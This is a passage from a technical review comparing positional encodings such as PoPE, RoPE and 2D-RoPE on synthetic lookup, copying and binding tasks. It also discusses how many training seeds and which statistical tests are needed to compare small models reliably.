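| Web text, 124 million parameters | 21.55 | 21.33 | 0.010 |
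| Web text, 253 million parameters | 18.88 | 18.55 | 0.018 |
| Web text, 774 million parameters | 15.85 | 15.45 | 0.026 |
| Bach chorales | 0.5081 | 0.4889 | 0.019 |
| Piano performances | 1.501 | 1.486 | 0.015 |
| Human genome | 4.217 | 4.152 | 0.065 |

PoPE did better every time, so the ranking carried over, but it reduced perplexity on text by only 1% to 2.5%. Its average accuracy on six language benchmarks was higher by 0.9 points in the smallest model, 0.02 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. In the smallest, a gain of 5.6 points on a test made from children's books accounts for the whole difference.

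The language gain may also have a different cause from the gain on the probe. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried a version of PoPE that replaces softplus with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This version still separates content from position, because the lengths can't be negative and so content can't shift the angle. Yet its perplexity was 21.55 at 124 million parameters, the same as RoPE's, and 18.90 at 253 million, slightly worse than RoPE's. This suggests that separation alone is not enough to improve results on text, although ReLU may also have hurt training, since it gives no gradient for negative inputs and some components may stop learning.

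### A second comparison on text

Lévy and colleagues also trained language models with PoPE and RoPE, and found PoPE slightly worse at every size. Their comparison includes HoPE, which leaves RoPE's slow pairs unrotated, and their own encoding, DaRoPE, which rotates the slow pairs by an amount that depends partly on a token's content. The table gives perplexity on held-out text at the training length. The largest models used a different dataset, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

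| Encoding | 124 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 18.95 | 15.16 | 17.70 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 18.92 | 15.10 | 17.67 |
| HoPE | 18.94 | 15.13 | 17.68 |
| DaRoPE | 18.95 | 15.09 | 17.70 |
| PoPE | 19.22 | 15.28 | 17.81 |
| No positional encoding | 250.63 | 20.15 | 19.56 |

At one billion parameters, PoPE is within 1% of the others, so for most purposes it matches them. But it does slightly worse, whereas in the original result it did better and its advantage seemed to grow with model size. Lévy and colleagues trained on about 20 billion tokens instead of 6.6 billion, with sequences four times as long and, for the smallest model, a peak learning rate five times as high. PoPE may have done better originally because it learned faster early on, an advantage that disappears with more training, or because the RoPE models were not well tuned. Differences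 this small could also be partly due to chance.

PoPE and the models without positional encoding did worse on average than the others on the 15 synthetic tasks that Lévy and colleagues used. They also had the highest perplexity at all three language model sizes. Results on this broader set of tasks therefore correctly predicted the direction of the difference for these language models, whereas results on indirect indexing did not.

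PoPE was strongest on the ten formal-language tasks, so it must have trailed overall because it lost on the other five, which test retrieval and position. If all 15 tasks have equal weight, its average deficit on those five must be more than twice its average lead on the ten. The researchers plot the scores for each task but don't list the numbers, so it is hard to compare the deficit on any one task with the 84-point lead.

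PoPE's result on DNA held up better, at least in rank. Lévy and colleagues removed duplicated stretches from the genome test set and repeated the comparison with a larger model. PoPE again had the lowest loss, at 4.3127. RoPE's loss was no higher than HoPE's 4.3164, so PoPE's lead over RoPE was at most about 0.004 nats, down from 0.065 in the original experiment. PoPE took 38.9 hours to train on this data, compared with 11.8 for DaRoPE, partly because PoPE's designers chose flexible code over the most efficient version.

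### Longer texts than in training

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that PoPE works well on texts ten times as long as those in training, but Lévy and colleagues found that it degrades within four times the training length. Both groups tested on PG-19, a collection of old books.

| | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest PoPE model | 774 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
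| Training length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Longest test | 10,240 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Starting value of PoPE's $\delta$ | zero | not stated |
| PoPE | remains largely stable | perplexity of 42.9 at positions 8,000 to 16,000 |
| RoPE | degrades badly | above 450 in the better of two versions |
| Best alternatives | YaRN, which PoPE beats | HoPE and DaRoPE, both around 19 |

Both studies found that PoPE extrapolates much better than RoPE, but they disagree about whether it does well enough to use. PoPE may have looked better in the original test partly because of the methods it was compared with. One of them, YaRN, slows RoPE's rotations so that longer texts stay within the angles seen in training. In the original test, YaRN was set up for 4,096 tokens and got much worse beyond that. Lévy and colleagues set it up for 16,384, and it then did about as well as HoPE and DaRoPE, though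 its results on shorter texts got somewhat worse.

The starting value of $\delta$ could also matter, because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that starting it at zero is important for length generalization. When $\delta$ started at zero, it stayed there for the slow components, so their scores were highest for nearby tokens. A random starting value can put a slow component's peak at a distance that never occurs in training, where nothing corrects it, and a longer text would then reach that peak. In a PoPE head with 128 entries, 37 components turn less than once in 4,096 tokens, so this could affect many components. Retraining the billion-parameter model with $\delta$ starting at zero would test this.

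How perplexity is averaged may add to the difference. Lévy and colleagues averaged only over late positions. An average over a whole text would partly hide a late failure. For example, if perplexity were 18 in the first half and 42.9 in the second, the overall figure would be about 28.

### Retrieval inside the language models

Models with nearly equal perplexity can differ greatly at retrieval. Lévy and colleagues gave their billion-parameter models a text that links a topic to a code word, followed by 2,048 unrelated tokens and a different topic with its own code word. The models then had to supply the first topic's code word. The model with DaRoPE ranked the correct word above the more recent one in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for RoPE with base 500,000, 51% for PoPE, 22% for RoPE with base 10,000 and 17% for HoPE.

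PoPE, with a base of 10,000, did much better than RoPE with the same base but worse than RoPE with the larger one. This gives some support to the ranking on indirect indexing, provided the base is held fixed. A PoPE model with the larger base would make the comparison fairer.

HoPE and DaRoPE also show that a large gap on a probe can shrink on practical tasks. They differed by 69 points on the probe above, but were almost level when Lévy and colleagues trained a 50-billion-parameter model with each. DaRoPE averaged 54.7% on 15 standard benchmarks and HoPE 54.3%. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, DaRoPE scored 27.7 and HoPE 26.1, mostly because DaRoPE was better at answering questions from several documents. With only one model per encoding, it is uncertain which is better on these tasks.

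The tension between content and position matters in some uses of large models. Wu and colleagues, in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, found that performance on reasoning tasks with long inputs fell mainly when a change of position alone made a head prefer a different token. Rescaling RoPE's fast pairs, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B. These best-case gains are much larger than the differences in perplexity between encodings.

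### When rankings carry over

Rankings seem to carry over best between similar designs. Dubinin and colleagues tested 11 designs on text and on three synthetic tasks (recall, selective copying and compression). Across all the designs, average synthetic score did not predict language performance, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. But the four versions of H-LRU, one of their own designs, rank in the same order on both measures. This fits the stronger correlation that Poli and colleagues found within a class, although four versions are few and some scores are very close. Versions of one design share most of their other strengths and weaknesses, so a difference on a synthetic task is less likely to be offset by other differences.

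To predict language results across different classes of model, a probe has to test something that text often requires and be hard enough that some designs fail. Recall meets the first condition, which is why it could explain the gap in *Zoology*, but easy versions no longer separate current designs. State tracking separates them well but matters little for perplexity. A varied set of tasks also seems safer than a single one, because PoPE's ranking changed from one task to another.

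The size of an improvement on a small task does not carry over to average loss on language, because that effect is the share of tokens that need the ability times the reduction in loss on each. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires something like indirect indexing, and that a better encoding raises the probability of the right token from 11% to 95%. This reduces loss by about 2.2 nats on each such token but only 0.002 nats on average, which would lower a perplexity of 20 to about 19.96.

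## The same tasks given to pretrained language models

A pretrained language model usually receives a lookup task in a prompt, with a description and a few solved examples. Its score depends on both what it learned from ordinary text and what its architecture can do. Altabaa and colleagues found that their small Transformers learned direct indexing at every length up to 256, but none of the five pretrained models they tested solved it at length 128 without written reasoning.

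### Indexing with and without written reasoning

The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt defined the task in plain English and gave three solved examples of length 12 before the test question. For indexing, the model had to name the letter at a given position in a row of letters from a to h, counting from zero. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one model reached 90% normalized accuracy at length 128. The models had some success with indexing on short inputs, but at length 128 they failed at indexing and at one, two and three hops of induction.

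The result was the reverse on Edge Existence, where the model must say whether a list contains a given arrow. Pretrained models solved it at length 128, while small models trained only on the final answer did not learn it.

Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning effort, and it solved most of the tasks up to length 128, including indexing and all three induction tasks. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition, and a task that asks whether three indexed bits are all 1. Some of the addition failures occurred because the length limit cut off 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the format.

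So the failure at indexing was a limit on what GPT-5 could do in a single pass with that prompt, not on GPT-5 as a system. A model that reasons in writing can easily get around the problem by writing a number next to each letter, as in "0 e, 1 h, 2 f", and then finding the number 97 by content. The word labels that Ebrahimi and colleagues added to their parity task worked the same way.

The small models could index in a single pass through four layers, so the pretrained models' failure doesn't show that indexing is too hard for one pass. But the small models had an easier version of the task. They were trained on strings of the right length, they had a separate token for every position, and the string always came at the start of the input. A pretrained model has to convert the digits of "97" into a number and count from wherever the string begins in the prompt, which makes the task more like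 indirect indexing.

### Looking left and looking right

In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining removes limits that theory predicts for Transformers. They used six retrieval tasks and four copying tasks, which differ in direction and in whether tokens repeat. In the retrieval tasks, the model is given a string and a query token, and must return the token next to where the query appears in the string.

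| Task | Example | Left or backward | Right or forward | Should work on longer inputs, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, query occurs once | c a b d, query a | c | b | yes |
| Retrieve at first occurrence | e a b c a d, query a | e | b | yes |
| Retrieve at last occurrence | e a b c a d, query a | c | d | no |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | c a b | b a c | c a b | yes |
| Copy, repeated tokens | c a a | a a c | c a a | no |

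When the query occurs only once, retrieval is indirect indexing with a fixed offset of −1 or +1. The predictions come from a version of C-RASP with added positional operations. If a program in this language solves a task, a Transformer with absolute or no positional encoding provably generalizes to longer inputs under an idealized form of training. Predictions that a Transformer will not generalize rest on earlier experiments rather than a proof. In theory, it makes no difference whether the offset is −1 or +1.

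The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, each in a basic and an instruction-tuned version. Every model did better on the rightward task than on the leftward one, at every length from 10 to 50 tokens and with every prompt template. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause it.

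Repetition also had effects that the theory does not predict. The models were poor at retrieving from the first occurrence, which should be one of the easier tasks. Copying strings with repeated tokens should be one of the harder tasks, but the models did it almost perfectly. The strings had at most 50 tokens, however, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

A model can use the induction circuit to retrieve the token to the right of a match. To retrieve the token to the left, it can use the same previous-token head with a different second step. In the string c a b d, that head stores a copy of c at the a, so an "anti-induction" head can find the a itself and return the c. Veitsman and colleagues found that removing induction heads greatly impaired forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while removing anti-induction heads did the opposite. The induction heads were stronger,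 probably because training on ordinary text favors predicting the next word far more than the previous one.

Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between directions. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens. It stayed perfect in both directions on the tasks theoretically expected to generalize, but got worse at retrieving from the last occurrence and at copying repeated tokens. These results include only runs that fit their training data, so they don't show how often fine-tuning works. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the Llama or Qwen models in which they had found the asymmetry.

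Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers remain bound by the length limits of the architecture. This is probably too strong for retrieval at the last occurrence. Retrieving the token to the right of the last occurrence is 1-hop induction, and some of the small models of Altabaa and colleagues generalized on that task from 32 tokens to 256. But their test used an alphabet of only four symbols, so the latest match is on average four places back, however long the string is. Veitsman and colleagues put every occurrence of the query in the first half of the string, so the match was further back in longer inputs. The small models also did best with relative positional encodings, whereas GPT-2 uses learned absolute ones. The limit may therefore depend on the distance to the match and on the encoding, rather than apply to Transformers in general.

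### Copying long strings

Copying takes one forward pass per token, and at each step the model has to find its place in the original. Repeated passages make this harder. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens made from shuffled Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Almost all errors began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head would have trouble at these points. But Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary, so many of its tokens are probably ambiguous in this way, which makes the pattern somewhat less informative. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly.

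In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer and more repetitive inputs. In June 2026, they gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus three kinds of material:

- strings of two symbols, built by repeatedly writing the string so far, a random symbol and the string again, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010
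- strings in which 95% of the symbols are a and the rest b
- lists of 200 to 500 numbers from simulated physical signals, which the model had to rewrite as a Python list

The two-symbol strings had 128 to 4,095 symbols, and the number lists repeated every 2 to 10 values. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. Wen and colleagues point out that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard in Olympiad mathematics in 2025, about a year before these tests.

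As in Zuhri and colleagues' multi-query recall test, an answer counted only if all of it was right, which exaggerates the effect of length. If a model copied each token with 99.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would copy 1,000 tokens perfectly 37% of the time and 4,000 tokens only 2% of the time. So the decline alone is not enough to support Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the models had learned a rule that works only at certain lengths.

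Their test of repetition is more informative because every string had 1,000 tokens. They repeated a short block of 4 to 10 tokens and flipped some tokens at random. With a 4-token block and 2% flips, 92% of the blocks survive intact. With a 10-token block and 10% flips, 35% do. The three models tested, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen, copied less accurately when more blocks survived intact.

Wen and colleagues propose that models mix two methods of copying. In the first, the model searches the original string for the last few tokens it wrote and copies what comes next, which fails when the same few tokens occur in several places. In the second, the model uses position. The next token to fetch is always the same distance back within one copy, but that distance depends on the length of the string, so a head with a fixed preferred distance can't handle strings of different lengths.

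There is a proof that no one-layer Transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding can copy all two-symbol strings of up to five tokens. Two layers with RoPE are enough, even for long strings. The frontier models have far more layers than that, so a lack of depth can't explain their failures.

The direct evidence for the mixture comes from a small two-layer RoPE model trained on strings of up to 100 tokens. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which can indicate a token's position, and some was based on matching context. The second layer attended to the right token, but also to wrong tokens nearby at regular intervals. On longer strings, the attention to the markers broke down. The frontier models fail in the way we would expect from this mixture, but nobody has examined their internals to check.

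### A two-dimensional encoding

Wen and colleagues designed 2D-RoPE to make copying by position easier. It gives each token a row and a column, and a line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. It rotates half of each query and key according to the token's row and the other half according to its column. If the copy starts on a new line, the token to fetch is a fixed number of rows up and columns across, however long the string is.

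They pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in this encoding, then fine-tuned both on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models, with 1.4 billion parameters, on strings like those used in fine-tuning.

| Encoding | 1K tokens (%) | 2K (%) | 4K (%) | 8K (%) | Common-sense benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.9 |
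| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 46.8 |

This is good evidence that the encoding matters, because both models had the same training. The comparison with the frontier models is less fair, since those weren't trained on the task. But fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Qwen3-8B, which uses RoPE, still failed after fine-tuning on the same data.

The results on the recursively built strings are harder to trust. For what should be the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, the main results list 87.3% at 8K tokens, but the appendix's learning-rate comparison lists 1.8%. One of the two seems to have its rows mixed up.

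2D-RoPE also depends on line breaks. With another separator, it lost most of its advantage on long strings. A variant that learns where rows begin kept the advantage in small-scale tests.

### How pretrained models bind names to attributes

Suppose a model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, it has to bind Bob to Thailand and not to France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by attaching a shared tag, or binding identifier, to both members of a pair. They describe the vector at the $k$-th name $e$ and the vector at the $k$-th country $a$ as sums:

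$$f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

The first part of each sum encodes the word, and the second encodes the pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag has the same $k$ as Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. To isolate the difference between the tags, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over many prompts, which cancelled out the countries themselves. They then added this difference to the vector at France and subtracted it from the one at Thailand. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both made the tags match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors in place of the tag differences barely lowered accuracy.

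The tags mark each pair as first or second, but they are not token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the RoPE angles so that the two names appeared to trade places, the answers barely changed. The experiment used only two pairs, so it could not show how well such tags work in longer lists.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts to reveal how a model finds its answer:

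- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the altered prompt and saved the last token's vector from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then put this vector into a run on the original prompt. The new answer depends on what the vector contains.

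| Mechanism | Information in the saved vector | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the position it indicated, so it located the right group approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise.

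The causal mask explains why a model needs the reflexive mechanism. For "Who loves tea?", a head can't find Tim by searching for tea, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and the vector at "Tim" can't contain a later word. The model has to get a pointer to Tim from the word "tea", then follow it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and on the lexical one when it came last.

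The saved vector might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, the researchers changed the altered prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the original prompt, such as "cod". The model did not answer "cod", which fits the pointer explanation because the original prompt contained no "cod" to retrieve. It did answer "cod" when they took the vector from one layer later, after retrieval.

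They also fitted a formula to the answers of Gemma 2 2B on one task. If the three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of group $i$ is

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the position, with a width $\sigma$ that varies along the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. The formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A purely positional rule that picks exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

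These numbers describe which mechanism determines the answer when the three disagree. In an ordinary prompt all three point to the same answer, so a weak positional signal doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, though it may in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences, the lexical mechanism weakened, and at 10,000 tokens of filler the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs.

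Imprecise position information could also contribute to the indexing failures, since a model that can't locate one of 20 groups exactly is unlikely to pick out one of 128 letters. The small model trained on symbolic programs also mixed methods, matching names but defaulting to the digit on line 1.

### Tokens, wording and tools

**Tokenization.** In most experiments on small models, each character is one token. The tokenizer of a pretrained model often merges several characters, so the units the model has to count aren't separate in its input. The string TzbkWoKD would probably become a few irregular chunks. Veitsman and colleagues avoided this by putting spaces between characters. Wen and colleagues chose, for each model, symbols that its tokenizer keeps separate, writing 000 and 111 instead of 0 and 1 where necessary. Altabaa and colleagues used spaces for indexing but wrote the numbers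 for binary addition as unbroken strings of bits, so merged tokens may account for some of the failures on addition.

**Prompt wording.** Veitsman and colleagues varied their instructions and examples. Accuracy changed with the prompt, but the advantage of the right over the left remained. Altabaa and colleagues used one wording per task. Their indexing prompt counts from zero, so a model that otherwise did the task correctly but counted from one would return the neighbouring letter and score about as badly as if it had guessed.

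A task may be easy because it resembles ordinary text. Veitsman and colleagues gave the models a log of changes to a program and asked them to list the identifiers of the changes, either in the order of the log or in reverse. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order but did worse in reverse. The Qwen models failed in both orders, but they could copy plain strings, so their failure is better evidence of unfamiliarity with such logs than of poor lookup.

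A model that can run code can index a string with a single line. This removes the need to count, but if the model has to type the string into the program first, it still has to copy it. This works well for short strings, because forward copying was nearly perfect up to 50 tokens, but a copy of a long, repetitive string may contain errors. The model avoids these copying errors only if the program can read the original directly, for example from a file. Veitsman and colleagues likewise suggest that models use a copy-and-paste tool for long strings without meaning, such as DNA sequences.

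## Comparing models from a few training runs

Many comparisons of small models on lookup tasks use one to five training runs per model. On these tasks, a model often either learns the mechanism and scores nearly 100%, or fails to learn it and stays near chance. Researchers usually report the mean accuracy and the standard deviation, but these are a good summary only when every run scores near the mean.

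### Runs that succeed or fail

One reason for the split is that accuracy on these tasks often stays flat for thousands of steps and then rises suddenly, at a different step for each seed. Suppose accuracy would rise after 60,000, 90,000 and 130,000 steps in three runs, but training stops at 100,000. The scores might be 100%, 100% and 10%, which gives a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 52 points. No run scored near 70%, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean, 18% to 122%, doesn't include the run that failed.

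Runs can also split because the training data fit more than one rule, and which rule a model learns depends on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small RoPE Transformers to add and to count, using 200 to 250 seeds for each model size, far more than usual. They tested the models on longer inputs than those in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low.

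As the models trained on addition got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the random seed.

Averages can also hide what changed. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider, while the mean among successful runs only rose. The dip came from a lower success rate, not from worse solutions. Another experiment trained each model with 80 seeds to turn English statements into questions. Three-layer runs clustered around 70%, while most six-layer runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, and either pattern could produce a mean of 70%.

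All-or-nothing scoring can create such clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly, and still found clusters. They also found them in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, resumed training, and repeated this 80 times. On a multiple-choice test, some runs scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing, but the loss on the training text showed no such split.

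Earlier work had found large differences between seeds on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither implies the other, they scored from 0% to 66%.

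McCoy and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment in which Liška and others trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining lookup tables. Most of the networks failed to generalize to new combinations, but a few generalized well. An experiment with only three seeds would very likely have missed those few.

Much of this evidence concerns inputs unlike the training data. Scores on familiar inputs can vary far less, as they did for BERT, so comparing models on length generalization probably requires more seeds than comparing them at the training lengths. But results can still vary on familiar inputs if the task has a long plateau.

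### Three seeds on indirect indexing

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained three seeds for each positional encoding. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely these runs determine the true mean, the average over all possible seeds. Researchers who always use such intervals capture the true mean 95% of the time, provided that the assumptions hold. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual interval is

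$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $t$ accounts for $s$ being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.09 for 20, so the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three runs and 0.47 with 20.

| Encoding | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.82 | 2.91 | 88 to 102 |
| RoPE on half the channels | 28.50 | 6.10 | 13 to 44 |
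| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.35 | 10.77 | 1 to 54 |
| RoPE | 11.16 | 2.45 | 5 to 17 |
| Learned | 10.08 | 0.19 | 9.6 to 10.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 1.90 | 0.04 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

These intervals assume that the published figures are sample standard deviations, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by two rather than three. If the divisor was three, the intervals would be 22% wider, but the conclusions below would not change.

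PoPE and RoPE are far apart, but these runs don't show which of the two half-and-half encodings scores higher. The 95% interval for the difference between those two runs from about −21 to +23 points. If the true difference were the observed 1.15 points, detecting it reliably would take roughly 900 seeds per encoding, which is hardly worth the effort for such a small difference.

Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for RoPE and for RoPE on half the channels overlap, but the interval for the difference between the two models runs from about 4 to 30 points in favour of the half-channel version. So leaving some channels unrotated probably helps.

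The upper end of PoPE's interval is above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which fits scores near 100% poorly. The assumption makes little difference to a gap of 84 points, but it would matter when comparing two encodings that both score about 95%.

The ALiBi runs varied a lot, but none solved the task, since no three scores with the published mean and standard deviation include one above 43%. The scores could have been, for example, 17%, 27% and 38%, or 21%, 21% and 40%. These possibilities have different implications for training, and publishing the three scores would have shown which is right.

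The interval for the learned encodings is misleadingly narrow because it ignores the limited size of the test set. With 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 10%, the choice of questions alone adds about ±0.6 points of uncertainty. More seeds will not reduce this uncertainty if every run answers the same questions.

On smaller test sets, sampling error from the finite test set can account for most of the apparent variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT model. The standard deviation of their test error was 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21 points. For a synthetic task, it is easy to reduce this sampling error by generating a larger test set.

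### Counting successes

Runs tend to either succeed or fail, so counting successes is often more informative. If success means at least 90% accuracy, all three PoPE runs succeeded and none of the three RoPE runs did.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if the encoding made no difference. Under that assumption, the three successes were equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and only two are as uneven as the actual result, with all three successes going to PoPE or all three to RoPE. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three seeds per model but still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

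The three failed RoPE runs also leave RoPE's success rate very uncertain. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, all three fail with probability $(1-p)^3$. The failures are compatible with any success rate up to 71%, where this probability falls to 2.5%, the usual cutoff for one end of a 95% interval.

| Seeds per model | Highest success rate compatible with no successes | p-value if one model always succeeds and the other never does |
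|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 17% | far below 0.00001 |

This seems to contradict the interval of 5% to 17% for RoPE's mean accuracy. That interval is narrow because the formula assumes a single bell curve, which excludes a second cluster near 100%. Counting successful runs does not require that assumption. If half of all RoPE runs solved the task, three runs would still all fail one time in eight.

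None of the 12 runs with the other four encodings succeeded either, so PoPE had the only three successes in 18 runs. If all six encodings had the same success rate, the chance of all three successes being PoPE's would be one in 816. PoPE is therefore very likely more reliable than the other encodings as a group under this training recipe, though the calculation doesn't give RoPE's own success rate.

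A smaller difference in reliability requires many more runs. Suppose one model succeeds half the time and another 90%. With three seeds each, the less reliable model does at least as well as the other in 24% of experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 20 seeds per model by the standard approximation, or about 25 with the exact test.

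### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, ran into these problems earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm with the same settings, divided into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different algorithms.

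Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, similarly compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", and found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031. When there is no real difference, a valid test at the 5% level gives a false alarm like this in one comparison out of 20, and some tests do worse with few runs. In their data, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, gave false alarms about 10% of the time with five seeds.

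With three runs, the bootstrap is even less reliable. Its standard 95% interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, because the bootstrap can only reuse those three scores. All three fall on the same side of the true median one time in four, so the interval contains the median only 75% of the time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

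Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a typical study would have found. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published results was probably better. They estimated that reliable comparisons need 50 to 100 runs when they use the median score across games, which was then the common measure. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and plotting the whole distribution of scores.

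Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much individual runs vary, because the interval shrinks with more runs while the variation stays the same. They ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and only about a third of the results were compatible with a bell curve. In one task, 30% of the runs failed, and a range of one standard deviation around the mean excluded all of those runs.

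A power calculation gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference in means. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies it to small gains in accuracy. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference, the number of seeds per model is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of five points, detecting a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per model, and detecting a gain of two points takes 99. If runs split evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard deviation is 50 points, and detecting a difference of ten points takes nearly 400 seeds per model.

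The standard deviation in this formula must be estimated, and small pilot studies tend to underestimate it. In a simulation with five runs, Colas and colleagues found that the estimate was about 6% too low on average but could easily be 40% too low. An error of 40% would lead researchers to plan for seven seeds when they needed 17. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the formula gives.

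### One learning rate for every model

More seeds reduce random error, but they don't correct for a training recipe that favours one model. If a model is trained with the wrong learning rate, 100 seeds may all fail, and the resulting interval would put its success rate at that learning rate below 4%.

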